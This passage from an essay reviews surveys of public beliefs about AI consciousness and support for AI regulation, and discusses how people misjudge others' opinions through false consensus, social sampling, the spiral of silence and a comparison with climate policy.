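The public's figure has a different weakness because answers can depend on the survey panel. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) has tracked American attitudes to AI minds since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares how two samples answered the same questions in the latest wave: 1,099 adults from panels that closely matched the census and 1,510 from Prolific. The samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. Prolific respondents were less likely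 to say sentient AI already exists (11% against 17%) but more likely to say it is possible (41% against 35%). Dreksler and colleagues' figure of 30% for 2034 could therefore be too high or too low for the country as a whole.

The wording of the question makes an even larger difference. Pauketat and colleagues report that the American public expects sentient AI within two to five years, decades earlier than 2050. They asked people to guess how many years it would be until robots or AIs are sentient, a wording that presupposes AI will become sentient. Dreksler and colleagues first gave a definition of subjective experience that sets a fairly high bar, then asked for the year when the chance reaches 50%.

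Researchers who guessed 2040 for the public were ten years too early by Dreksler and colleagues' figure, but at least ten years too late by the AIMS figure.

### Do people project their own forecasts?

People who expect conscious AI soon may also think that others expect it soon. Everyone who answered in the percentage format gave both a forecast for 2034 and a guess about their own group. One could therefore run a simple test for false consensus by splitting the researchers at the median forecast and comparing the two halves' guesses.

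Dreksler and colleagues don't break the guesses down by respondents' own forecasts, and the overall averages can't show whether there was false consensus. The researchers' mean guess of 44% could come from high and low forecasters all guessing about 44%, which would mean no false consensus. It could also come from high forecasters guessing 54% and low forecasters guessing 34%, which would suggest false consensus.

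Even a 20-point difference would not prove bias, for the reason Dawes gave. Krueger and Clement's stricter test isn't possible here because these respondents guessed only one forecast for each group.

### How many people think AI is conscious now?

Forecasts are numbers, so people can guess what others predict. The right guess is harder to define for beliefs about present-day systems, because the share of people who "think AI is conscious" depends on who counts as thinking so.

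The best-known figure comes from *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), in which 300 US adults rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). About a third chose 1. Colombatto and Fleming count the other 67%, who chose any higher number, as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT.

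About a year later, in the summer of 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used the same scale with 410 US adults. This time 43% chose 1 and 57% chose a higher number. The mean rating was 21.5, but the median was 6. Most participants therefore count as believers if a believer is anyone who rated ChatGPT above 1, but not if the cutoff is 6 or higher.

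The fall from 67% to 57% is larger than chance would normally produce. Unlike the earlier participants, those in 2024 also did a quiz with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. But those who did the quiz before giving their ratings gave slightly higher ratings than those who did it afterwards, so the quiz probably didn't cause the fall.

In a Polish survey of 1,736 people, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT on a 1–100 scale. The AIMS survey simply asked whether sentient robots or AIs exist, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as the options.

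| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 US adults, mid-2023 | Rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 | 67% above 1 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 US adults, July–August 2024 | Rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 | 57% above 1; median 6 |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 people in Poland | Rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 | 74% at least minimal |
| Dreksler and colleagues | US adults, May 2024 | Chance that an AI system with subjective experience exists | Median 5%; mean 16% |
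| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,099 US adults, November–December 2024 | Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |

The AIMS answers alone can be reported in three different ways. Among all respondents, 17% believe that sentient AI exists, and among those who gave a definite answer, 27% do. If "not sure" counts as allowing some possibility, the share of all respondents who at least allow the possibility is 55%, close to the majority that Colombatto and colleagues found that summer.

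Colombatto and colleagues' median rating of 6 is also very close to the median probability of 5% that Dreksler and colleagues found in another Prolific sample two months earlier. Dreksler and colleagues conclude that the public thinks AI systems are unlikely to have subjective experience now, while Colombatto and colleagues conclude that most people see some possibility of it. Both conclusions are correct, since a person who puts the chance at 5% considers it unlikely but possible.

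### What a rating of 6 means

Ratings on the 1–100 scale are hard to interpret. The labels at both ends include the word "clearly", so some people may report how sure they are that ChatGPT is conscious, while others may report how conscious they think it is. A 6 could therefore mean "almost certainly not conscious" or "conscious, but only a little". Colombatto takes the second reading in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*, describing a range from people who attribute "a little bit of consciousness" to ChatGPT to those who consider it as conscious as a human.

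Other answers from the same participants suggest that most of them did not imagine ChatGPT having a rich inner life. Colombatto and colleagues asked them to rate its capacity for 20 specific mental states. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, but only 12 for those related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt.

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were also no more likely to follow its advice. In the quiz, participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their answer. Those who gave higher consciousness ratings changed their answers slightly less often, if anything, while those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more. This doesn't prove that the consciousness ratings were insincere, since a being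 can have feelings without knowing much about geography. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reviews proposals that statements attributing consciousness to chatbots might be figures of speech, literal beliefs, or something between make-believe and full belief.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which a total of 3,455 participants imagined future AI systems that no one could distinguish from humans in behaviour, appearance or function. On average, they attributed about as much consciousness to these systems as to an ant, and far less than to a chimpanzee. The ratings rose when the system had a body, when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain, and when the participant formed an emotional connection with it. They rose most when a human gradually turned into the AI while keeping their memories.

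The 67% in Colombatto and Fleming's study would include someone who thinks an ant has slight conscious experience and ChatGPT has about as much, though many would call that person a sceptic. The average also obscures considerable disagreement about the more advanced systems, which many participants rated very low and many others very high.

### From "some possibility" to "just like humans"

People have changed the meaning of the 67% figure as they have repeated it. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, began its press release by accurately stating that two thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness", but later quoted her as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* opened by reporting that most people believe these systems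 have conscious experiences "just like humans". Its headline also misdescribed the sample, which was US residents in general rather than ChatGPT users.

Academic papers have made similar changes. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* says that most participants in the study claimed ChatGPT was conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites the study as evidence that chatbots tend to elicit "high attributions of consciousness", though it then correctly says that most participants attributed "at least some form" of consciousness. The median in the follow-up study was 6 out of 100, which is hard to describe as high.

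People who read a claim about what most people think may adopt it. How wrong they then appear in a poll depends on how the pollster defines a believer. Suppose a reader of the Live Science article tells a pollster that 67% of Americans think AI is conscious. That guess is 50 points too high if the pollster compares it with the 17% who told AIMS that sentient AI exists. If the pollster instead counts every rating above 1 as belief, the guess is 10 points too high by the 2024 figure and exactly right by the 2023 one.

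A pollster can prevent this by including the cut-off in the question. People could guess how many of 100 adults would choose the lowest point on the scale, or how many would answer "yes", "no" and "not sure" when asked whether conscious AI exists today.

### Predicting the public

Before the first AIMS wave in 2021, the survey team registered predictions of how Americans would answer. Pauketat and colleagues report that Americans have since attributed more mind to AI, and shown it more moral consideration, than the team predicted. The AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, by contrast, mostly guessed too high, although they were guessing a forecast, while the AIMS predictions covered attitudes in general.

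Other predictions have yet to be tested. In *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions*, Lucius Caviola reports that he and Brad Saad surveyed 67 experts in 2025, and that their median estimate was a 50% chance that conscious AI could exist by mid-century. That is close to the forecasts of both groups in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. Caviola also expects the public debate to become "heated and messy", with some people insisting that AI is obviously not conscious and others concluding too quickly that it is. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* likewise suggests that opinions could diverge sharply as AI systems become more capable and humanlike.

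Nobody can test these predictions yet, partly because all the American figures above date from 2023 and 2024. Later waves of AIMS could test them. In late 2024, 38% of Americans were not sure whether sentient AI exists. The public will have split much as Caviola expects if that group shrinks while "yes" and "no" both grow, but not if nearly all of the undecided move to the same side.

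## What people think others believe about AI danger and regulation

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI regulation in many ways, but no published survey appears to have asked people how many others support it, how many others fear AI, or what the other political party thinks. The claim that the public is pluralistically ignorant about AI regulation is therefore untested. It rests on polls in which a majority wants regulation, and on studies of climate policy, which a majority of about the same size supported and Americans badly underestimated how many people did. A few studies have asked people what others think or do about AI, but these studies are about using AI, and the most closely related one suggests the opposite error from the pharmacist's.

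### What Americans say they want

Checking whether people misjudge public opinion on AI regulation requires a measure of that opinion. The best available is probably *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said too little.

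The centre repeated the question in June and July with 1,320 people, most of whom had also answered in the spring. This time 68% said too little, according to the full tables in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The increase is small enough to be due to chance.

Figures for smaller groups are less reliable. For independents in the spring survey, the tables give 61%, but the press release gives 72%. The tables count people who named no party as independents, which may explain the difference. The group also has only 162 members. Anyone testing what people think independents believe would first have to resolve this discrepancy.

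Two other polls from June 2026 found larger majorities for more specific rules. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), and 89% agreed that AI companies should have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The AI Policy Institute, which polls the public about advanced AI and publishes the results for policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). These voters came from online panels whose members had volunteered, and the poll mostly had them choose between two policies.

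Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers feelings about AI rather than policy. All the results below come from June and July 2026.

| Pollster | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults | Should the government be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk? | Yes 81% |
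| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same voters | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults | How does the growing use of AI in daily life make you feel? | More concerned than excited 52%, equally both 37%, more excited 9% |

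The wording probably enlarged some of these majorities. The AI Policy Institute's description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, so it was unlikely to attract many people.

Verasight's respondents may also have been quick to agree with proposals. When Verasight asked about a law that would make AI companies give half their stock to a publicly owned fund, 69% supported it, a surprisingly large share for such a drastic measure.

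Support for a ban depends on the alternative. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% of the voters the institute polled chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose it. Someone who guesses that 40% of voters want a ban is 23 points too low by the first figure and 19 points too high by the second. Similarly, 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative were centres with no AI rules, but 38% would if the centres came with safety requirements.

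Support for some kind of binding rule is much steadier. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. In the five questions that offered a lighter approach, at most 24% chose it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, reports that nearly two thirds of voters support government regulation. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both parties favour a federal agency for AI, in surveys covering 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts.

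Citizens of other countries seem to want similar things. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries with different political systems and economies. Participants evaluated packages of policies whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered to them. Participants strongly supported regulating AI, and generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to industry self-regulation, and international rules to national ones. A six-country survey in AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) also found citizens much less keen on deregulation than their governments.

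### How many people fear AI

Estimates of how many people think AI is dangerous vary more. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (summarised in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In another poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI will threaten the future of humanity (Cobb County Courier, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). But *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), a US study, concludes that most people disagree with such views.

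The 63% doesn't necessarily contradict that study, because people can think a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, which is how many view consciousness in ChatGPT. Researchers surveying what people think others believe would have to specify whether they are asking how many people think disaster is possible or how many expect it, because the two answers could be very different.

Polls agree more closely on the pace of AI development, a less dramatic subject. In an October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A majority had also said so in May, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026).

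Poll results diverge when a question mentions China. The Politico respondents were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, reports that they consistently chose rules over keeping the lead. The wording, the samples and the seven months between the polls could all have contributed to the difference.

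### Are the parties moving apart?

People who know little about the other party's view of AI may guess it from the party's reputation. For example, they may guess that Republicans oppose AI regulation because the party has a reputation for disliking regulation. Whether that guess is wrong depends on the question asked and, perhaps increasingly, on the year.

Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. In 2021, only 31% of Democrats felt that way, and Republicans were more worried than Democrats.

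The 2026 polls show little sign of a widening partisan gap on regulation itself. In the Annenberg surveys, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say "too little" in the spring and 22 points more likely in the summer. Verasight found a two-point gap on publishing safety tests, and the AI Policy Institute found a five-point gap on mandatory standards. The Annenberg gap may be larger because those surveys ask people to judge the government's record, and Republicans have reason to judge a Republican administration more favorably.

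Attitudes to AI companies have diverged more. Democrats and Republicans viewed these companies about equally favourably in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats had become more hostile and Republicans more positive, according to Axios Harris polling reported by The Washington Times (2026). The international AI race may also divide voters. Goddard reports that many people in the Politico poll, particularly Trump voters, wanted to stay ahead of other countries. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

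The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes AI as less polarised than other subjects, partly because of answers to a question about whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the largest share for any issue. This is fairly weak evidence of agreement between the parties, because 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have handled AI regulation better. That 65-point gap was smaller than the gaps on immigration and inflation, which were around 75 points.

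Another Verasight experiment shows how party loyalties could affect support for a new proposal. The survey told a random half of respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had suggested the law on AI companies' stock. Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research suggesting that voters will fit AI into existing party disputes about unions, companies and markets. This had not yet happened on a large scale when Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI was not strongly polarising.

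A Democrat who assumes that most Republicans oppose AI regulation is mistaken. Nobody has measured how many Democrats assume this, or what Republicans assume about Democrats.

### The nearest direct evidence

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) comes closest to directly testing what people think others believe about AI danger. It reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. People consistently underestimated how positive others' attitudes to AI were. Those who did were less willing to adopt AI themselves (a medium-sized effect), partly because it seemed riskier to them.

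If Americans resemble the participants in these studies, they think others are less positive about AI than they are, and may even overestimate how many people worry about it. The pharmacist in the invented town made the opposite mistake of thinking her neighbours liked AI or didn't care about it.

That would not necessarily make them overestimate support for regulation, because people can like a technology and still want rules for it. In the spring Annenberg survey, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country still said the government had done too little to regulate it. Someone could therefore underestimate both how many people like AI and how many want it regulated.

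The pattern may be different for behaviour. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI tools for communication more often than they would themselves. As in the Princeton drinking surveys, this gap suggests that people misjudge each other, unless they played down their own interest.

In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans about how ChatGPT affects them and how it affects others, and examined how the difference between the two predicts attitudes toward regulating it. They started from the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that media influence others more than themselves. This effect concerns how vulnerable people think others are, not what they think others believe about regulation. Someone who thinks ChatGPT will mislead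 her neighbours may support regulation for that reason and still know exactly how many of them support it too.

There is also a little evidence about people who work on AI. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites a University College London survey in which AI researchers tended to attribute public distrust to low AI literacy. Researchers could be wrong about why the public is wary and still know how many people are. The public's and AI experts' own views on regulation are nearly identical. The magazine reports Pew figures from 2025 in which 58% of the public and 56% of AI experts feared that regulation would not go far enough.

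A pollster could test the claim about regulation cheaply by using the Annenberg question and asking each respondent to divide 100 American adults among "too little", "about right" and "too much", then do the same for 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans. People's guesses usually drift toward the middle of the scale. With true support at 68%, that tendency alone could lower the average guess to about 59%, so only a considerably lower figure would suggest a misjudgment specific to AI.

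### What happened with climate policy

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) ran almost the same survey on climate change, in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*. They asked a representative sample of 6,119 Americans to estimate public concern about the climate and support for major policies, including a carbon tax and a Green New Deal. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the policies, but the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%, a gap of at least 23 points for every policy. A tendency to guess closer to 50% can't explain why the average guesses fell below 50% when actual support was above it. Depending on the question, 80% to 90% of people guessed too low.

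Supporters of these policies outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but Americans believed nearly the opposite. They made this mistake in every state and every demographic group that Sparkman and colleagues examined. Conservatives, who supported the policies less, underestimated support by more, as false consensus would predict. Among people with the same politics, those who lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news also gave lower estimates. Sparkman and colleagues treat these correlations as preliminary evidence about the causes.

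Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) found a similar error worldwide, in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. They interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, asking whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming and what share of their compatriots would. 69% were willing, but the average guess was 43%, which was 26 points too low. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) gives the same two percentages.

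The American study is the better guide to AI regulation, despite covering only one country. Andre and colleagues asked people to guess how many others would give up money, and anyone who thinks people are selfish will guess low. A law that makes AI companies test their products has no obvious cost to the average voter, so a cynic has less reason to guess low about support for it. Andre and colleagues also asked one question much like those in the AI polls, and 89% of people said their government should do more about global warming, but nobody was asked to guess that figure.

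### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Support for binding AI rules mostly falls between 59% and 81% in the polls above, about the same as the 66% to 80% support for the climate policies. When support is this high, people can underestimate it by a wide margin.

AI regulation, like climate policy, also has rich and visible opponents. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes the campaign to stop American states from regulating AI. Republican leaders twice failed to attach such a measure to bills that Congress had to pass. President Trump then ordered advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz soon published its own proposal for Congress. Toscano and Stone wrote their report for a think tank that takes sides in this dispute, but these events are public. In the AI Policy Institute's poll,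 only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. People who judged public opinion by the debate in Washington could easily think the figure was much higher, although they might also conclude from the measure's two failures that it was unpopular.

Another plausible argument is that people rarely discuss AI policy with each other, but the polls don't measure how often they do. In the summer Annenberg survey, 76% of people said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, but they could have got all of that from the news without learning what their neighbours think.

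News coverage is also a reason to doubt the comparison, since several of the polls above appeared under headlines saying that most Americans want regulation or think AI is moving too fast. But publicity alone evidently doesn't keep people from misjudging what the majority thinks. Pollsters had been publishing majorities for climate policy for years before 2022, and most Americans still guessed wrong.

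Popular culture may be a better reason for doubt. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told Rob Wiblin that a notable share of people who answered open-ended questions about AI mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Someone who has seen many films and heard many jokes about dangerous AI may well assume that fear of it is common, and in that case would not make the pharmacist's mistake.

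Climate policy has also been more partisan than AI regulation. American conservatives have heard for decades that their side opposes climate policy, and consumers of conservative news underestimated support for it the most. AI has no such history, and the parties' voters still mostly agree about how to regulate it. If partisan messages caused much of the error about climate policy, people should underestimate support for AI regulation less, at least for now. The error could grow if the parties divide, since voters might then assume that the other party's typical supporters share the views of its loudest politicians.

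The most fundamental objection is that many opinions about AI may be too weak for anyone to misjudge. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared the same people's answers in the spring and the summer. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for new data centres nearby, where 1 would mean that people stayed in the same order from most to least favourable. The centre doesn't give a figure for the regulation question. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was 0.66, so these opinions are about as stable as a habit that can easily change in four months. In the spring, a third of respondents were also unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation.

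People may not be thinking of the same technology when they answer questions about AI. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by the research firm secondraven, compares two polls from 2025 that seem to conflict. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans were almost evenly split. In Pew's survey, concern far outweighed excitement. The firm repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, used AI-assisted interviews to find out what they had in mind, and found that they were judging different things.

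This objection is strong for some questions and weak for others. People who think most Americans would leave AI companies to regulate themselves are wrong according to all of these polls, however worded. But no stable figure could prove someone wrong for guessing that half the country would accept falling behind China to make AI safer, or that a third would ban more powerful systems.

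## How mistaken beliefs about public opinion arise and persist

Someone who has never seen a poll on AI regulation can still guess how many people support it, based on their own opinion, the people they know, what they read, or how often the subject comes up. Each of these can mislead them, though not always in the same direction.

### Generalising from oneself

If people project their own opinions onto others, guesses about support for AI regulation will show a false consensus effect. Dawes pointed out that some of this effect may be reasonable. But if supporters and opponents project equally, projection alone should keep the average guess about a majority view above 50%. Americans' average guesses of public support for popular climate policies were around 40%, so something else must have lowered them.

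*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* describes both projection and "a systematic downward bias" in the 125-country climate survey. In countries where more people were willing to pay for climate action, people also thought more of their compatriots were willing. But this correlation would also appear without projection if people had some accurate sense of how willing their compatriots were.

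For AI, the results that Dreksler and colleagues report can't show whether people projected their own forecasts.

### The people one knows

*A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2018) proposes that people answer questions about the country by recalling their friends, relatives and acquaintances. Its example is a country where 60% vote red and 40% vote blue. People tend to mix with others like themselves, so a red voter's circle might be 72% red and a blue voter's 42% red.

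A red voter guessing the national share of red voters knows that her friends are not typical, so she leaves out the tenth of them who are most like her. That leaves 90 of every 100 people she knows, of whom 62 (69%) vote red. She also fails to recall one in ten of those red voters, so she guesses 62%. A blue voter who goes through the same steps guesses 42%. The guesses differ by 20 points, although neither voter gave any special weight to their own opinion.

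The difference can also reverse. If friends are less alike, so that red voters' circles are 63% red and blue voters' are 56% red, the same steps produce guesses of 53% and 56%. Red voters now think their party is less popular than blue voters think it is, which psychologists call false uniqueness.

In both versions, the average guess across all voters is 54%, which is 6 points too low. Under these assumptions, the average guess always equals the true share of red voters multiplied by the chance of recalling a red voter. This holds however similar friends are, because the share of red voters in people's social circles averages out to the true share. Similarity among friends can therefore explain why supporters and opponents of AI regulation make different guesses, but not why both would guess far too low. For the average guess to be 40% when true support is 70%, people would have to forget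 more than four in ten of the supporters they know. When Galesic and colleagues fitted the model to real answers, people forgot at most a quarter.

The evidence for the model is fairly good. A national sample of Dutch adults described their own circles and the whole country on ten characteristics, such as income and health problems. The average of their descriptions of their circles closely matched the true national figures, while their guesses about the country were less accurate. In a smaller study of 50 Americans and 50 Germans, false consensus was larger for characteristics on which friends resembled each other more, though that relationship is uncertain because the study covered only ten characteristics per country. Still, the Princeton students misjudged how comfortable even their friends were with drinking, so people don't always know their own circles well, and they may find attitudes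 harder to judge than incomes.

Under the model, an engineer whose friends all work at technology companies should misjudge the public more than someone with a mixed circle. Most people probably don't choose their friends by their views on AI, and voters of both parties mostly agree about regulating it, so supporters and opponents of regulation should make similar guesses about public opinion. Checking this would require asking people what their friends think about AI, whereas Galesic and colleagues asked about topics such as smoking, charity and belief in God.

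### Loud voices online and in the news

Most members of online communities read without posting, so readers learn mainly what a small number of active members think. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) studied r/politics, a large forum for American political news. They found that 74.4% of the links members posted went to liberal-leaning sources, but only 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal. Part of that difference may arise because members can only post articles from an approved list of outlets.

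They then asked 58 American members of twelve political forums whether they would share their view on subjects such as abortion or military spending in an imagined discussion where nobody had yet expressed it. Those who thought most of the forum agreed with them said they were likely to share it 47.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for those who thought they lacked a majority. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the second group would stay silent 72.1% of the time, but the first group would also stay silent more than half the time.

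None of the topics was AI. If the same thing happens with AI, readers will overestimate support for whichever view seems popular on the forum they read, and people on different forums will make opposite mistakes.

News can mislead in a similar way. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) gives the example of outlets that saturate their coverage with anti-vaccine protests attended by only a vocal minority. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann thought the media strongly influence what people believe is popular. Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence*, a teaching text on her theory, lists three reasons: the media are everywhere, they repeat themselves, and their accounts resemble each other.

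In AI coverage, the effect would depend on whom journalists quote. Company leaders who warn against heavy regulation could make readers think that few people want it, while activists who warn of human extinction could make them think that most people are terrified. A newspaper that quotes both groups and few others could cause both errors in the same reader. To test this, researchers would have to count the people quoted in AI stories and compare readers' guesses about public opinion with the stories they read. The clearest AI example so far is Live Science's headline about ChatGPT users, which misstated public opinion without quoting anybody.

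### Reading silence as agreement

People also draw conclusions from silence. Someone who never hears complaints about AI may decide that the neighbours are content with it. But some people who like AI also keep quiet about it, so those who hear mostly complaints will underestimate how many others like the technology. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* found that people do underestimate this.

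Silence may also change private opinion. Lütz and Wardil simulated groups of 20 whose members take turns either doing what they privately want or copying the others. If members copy each other too often, almost nobody breaks the initial silence. Their private preferences gradually shift to match their behaviour, until nobody wants to act any more. The misperception then disappears because members' silence reflects what they want. Real groups may not work this way, but this could be one reason why opinions on rarely discussed subjects are weak.

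### The spiral of silence

Noelle-Neumann's theory, from 1974, adds fear. It has four steps:

1. People are afraid of social isolation, so they watch for signs of which views are popular.
2. Those who think they are in the minority become less willing to speak, and those who think they are in the majority speak freely.
3. Everyone therefore hears less of the supposed minority view, which seems even rarer than before.
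4. More of its holders fall silent, and the process repeats.

A view can seem to die out in this way even though as many people hold it as ever. The theory allows for exceptions, including a "hard core" who speak up whatever others think. It applies mainly to morally charged subjects. It is debatable whether AI regulation is one, but AI consciousness may become one if people start to argue about machine rights.

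Researchers have tested the second step many times. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis of 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak. If half of people thought they were in the majority, that correlation would mean that 55% of them spoke up, compared with 45% of the others. The relationship was no weaker online. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, meaning those they experience in their own lives. AI may become more obtrusive as it affects people's jobs and schools.

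Most such studies measure people only once, although a spiral should develop over time. *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* reports a survey that questioned people about unemployment three times. Changes in how popular people believed their view to be correlated with changes in their willingness to express it, as the theory predicts.

To see whether effects of this size are enough to hide a majority, suppose 70% of people support AI licensing but all think they are in the minority, while the 30% who oppose it think they are in the majority. The table shows how many of the opinions people hear would then be supportive.

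| Source of the silencing effect | Supporters who speak | Opponents who speak | Support among the opinions people hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis, all studies | 45% | 55% | 66% |
| Zhao and colleagues, all subjects | 28% | 47% | 58% |
| Meta-analysis, obtrusive issues with family, friends or neighbours | 33% | 67% | 53% |
| Zhao and colleagues, affirmative action | One for every 4.1 opponents, if the camps were equal | | 36% |

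In the first three rows, most of the people who speak are supporters, so anyone who listened carefully would discover that the town supports licensing, and the spiral would stop. The 30% sound like the majority only if they are more than 2.3 times as likely to speak as the 70%. Affirmative action, the subject with the largest difference in the Reddit study, is well above that threshold. The average effect in the research is far below it, so fear of isolation probably can't hide a large majority unless the news is also lopsided or the subject is unusually touchy.

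### Who keeps quiet about AI

In *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance*, Binst, Bircan and Smets (2025) analysed a 2019 survey of 27,382 people across the European Union. When interviewers asked whether people should be told that an app uses AI, 7% said "don't know". On the more abstract question of how to make sure that companies develop AI ethically, 11.9% did.

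These answers varied with social position. In Binst and colleagues' statistical model, a young, well-educated male professional with no money problems had a 1.6% chance of giving no opinion on the abstract question, compared with 6.9% for a farmer or fisherman who was otherwise the same. Women, older people and those with less education also said "don't know" more often, as did people who felt they did not understand what was going on in the world.

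People who answer "don't know" often have no view, so these people were not necessarily hiding one. Since almost nine in ten people answered even the hardest question, missing answers could not have concealed a large majority. But people may tell an interviewer things they never mention to their neighbours. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

People who know the most about AI may also talk about it the most. Pew Research Center found that 53% of American men and 41% of women had heard a lot about AI, as had 60% of people with postgraduate degrees and 38% of those who had at most finished high school. If the groups that have heard more also talk more, educated men's views are overrepresented in conversations about AI. That would distort people's guesses about public opinion only on questions where educated men differ from everyone else.

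Several surveys have asked about embarrassment over using AI, but not over having opinions about it. In Verasight's *Few Americans worry about backlash for using AI at work or school* (2025), 29% of 1,000 people worried about a backlash and 36% did not. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports that 28% of Americans who use AI several times a day have hidden their use from a partner or relative. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans believe AI will positively impact society* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 14% of people who avoid chatbots said fear of being judged was one reason.

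In the research that Setionago describes, people expected others to use AI for communication more than they would themselves. When people hide their AI use, others should underestimate how common it is, so either concealment is too rare to matter or other influences outweigh it.

### False praise and sudden change

In 1989, the economist Timur Kuran used preference falsification to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. Citizens who dislike their government praise it because criticising it is risky. Their praise makes the government look popular, which gives others a reason to join in. Private opinion needn't change for this apparent support to collapse. Once a few people criticise the government, it becomes safer for the next few, and a government that seemed secure can fall within weeks.

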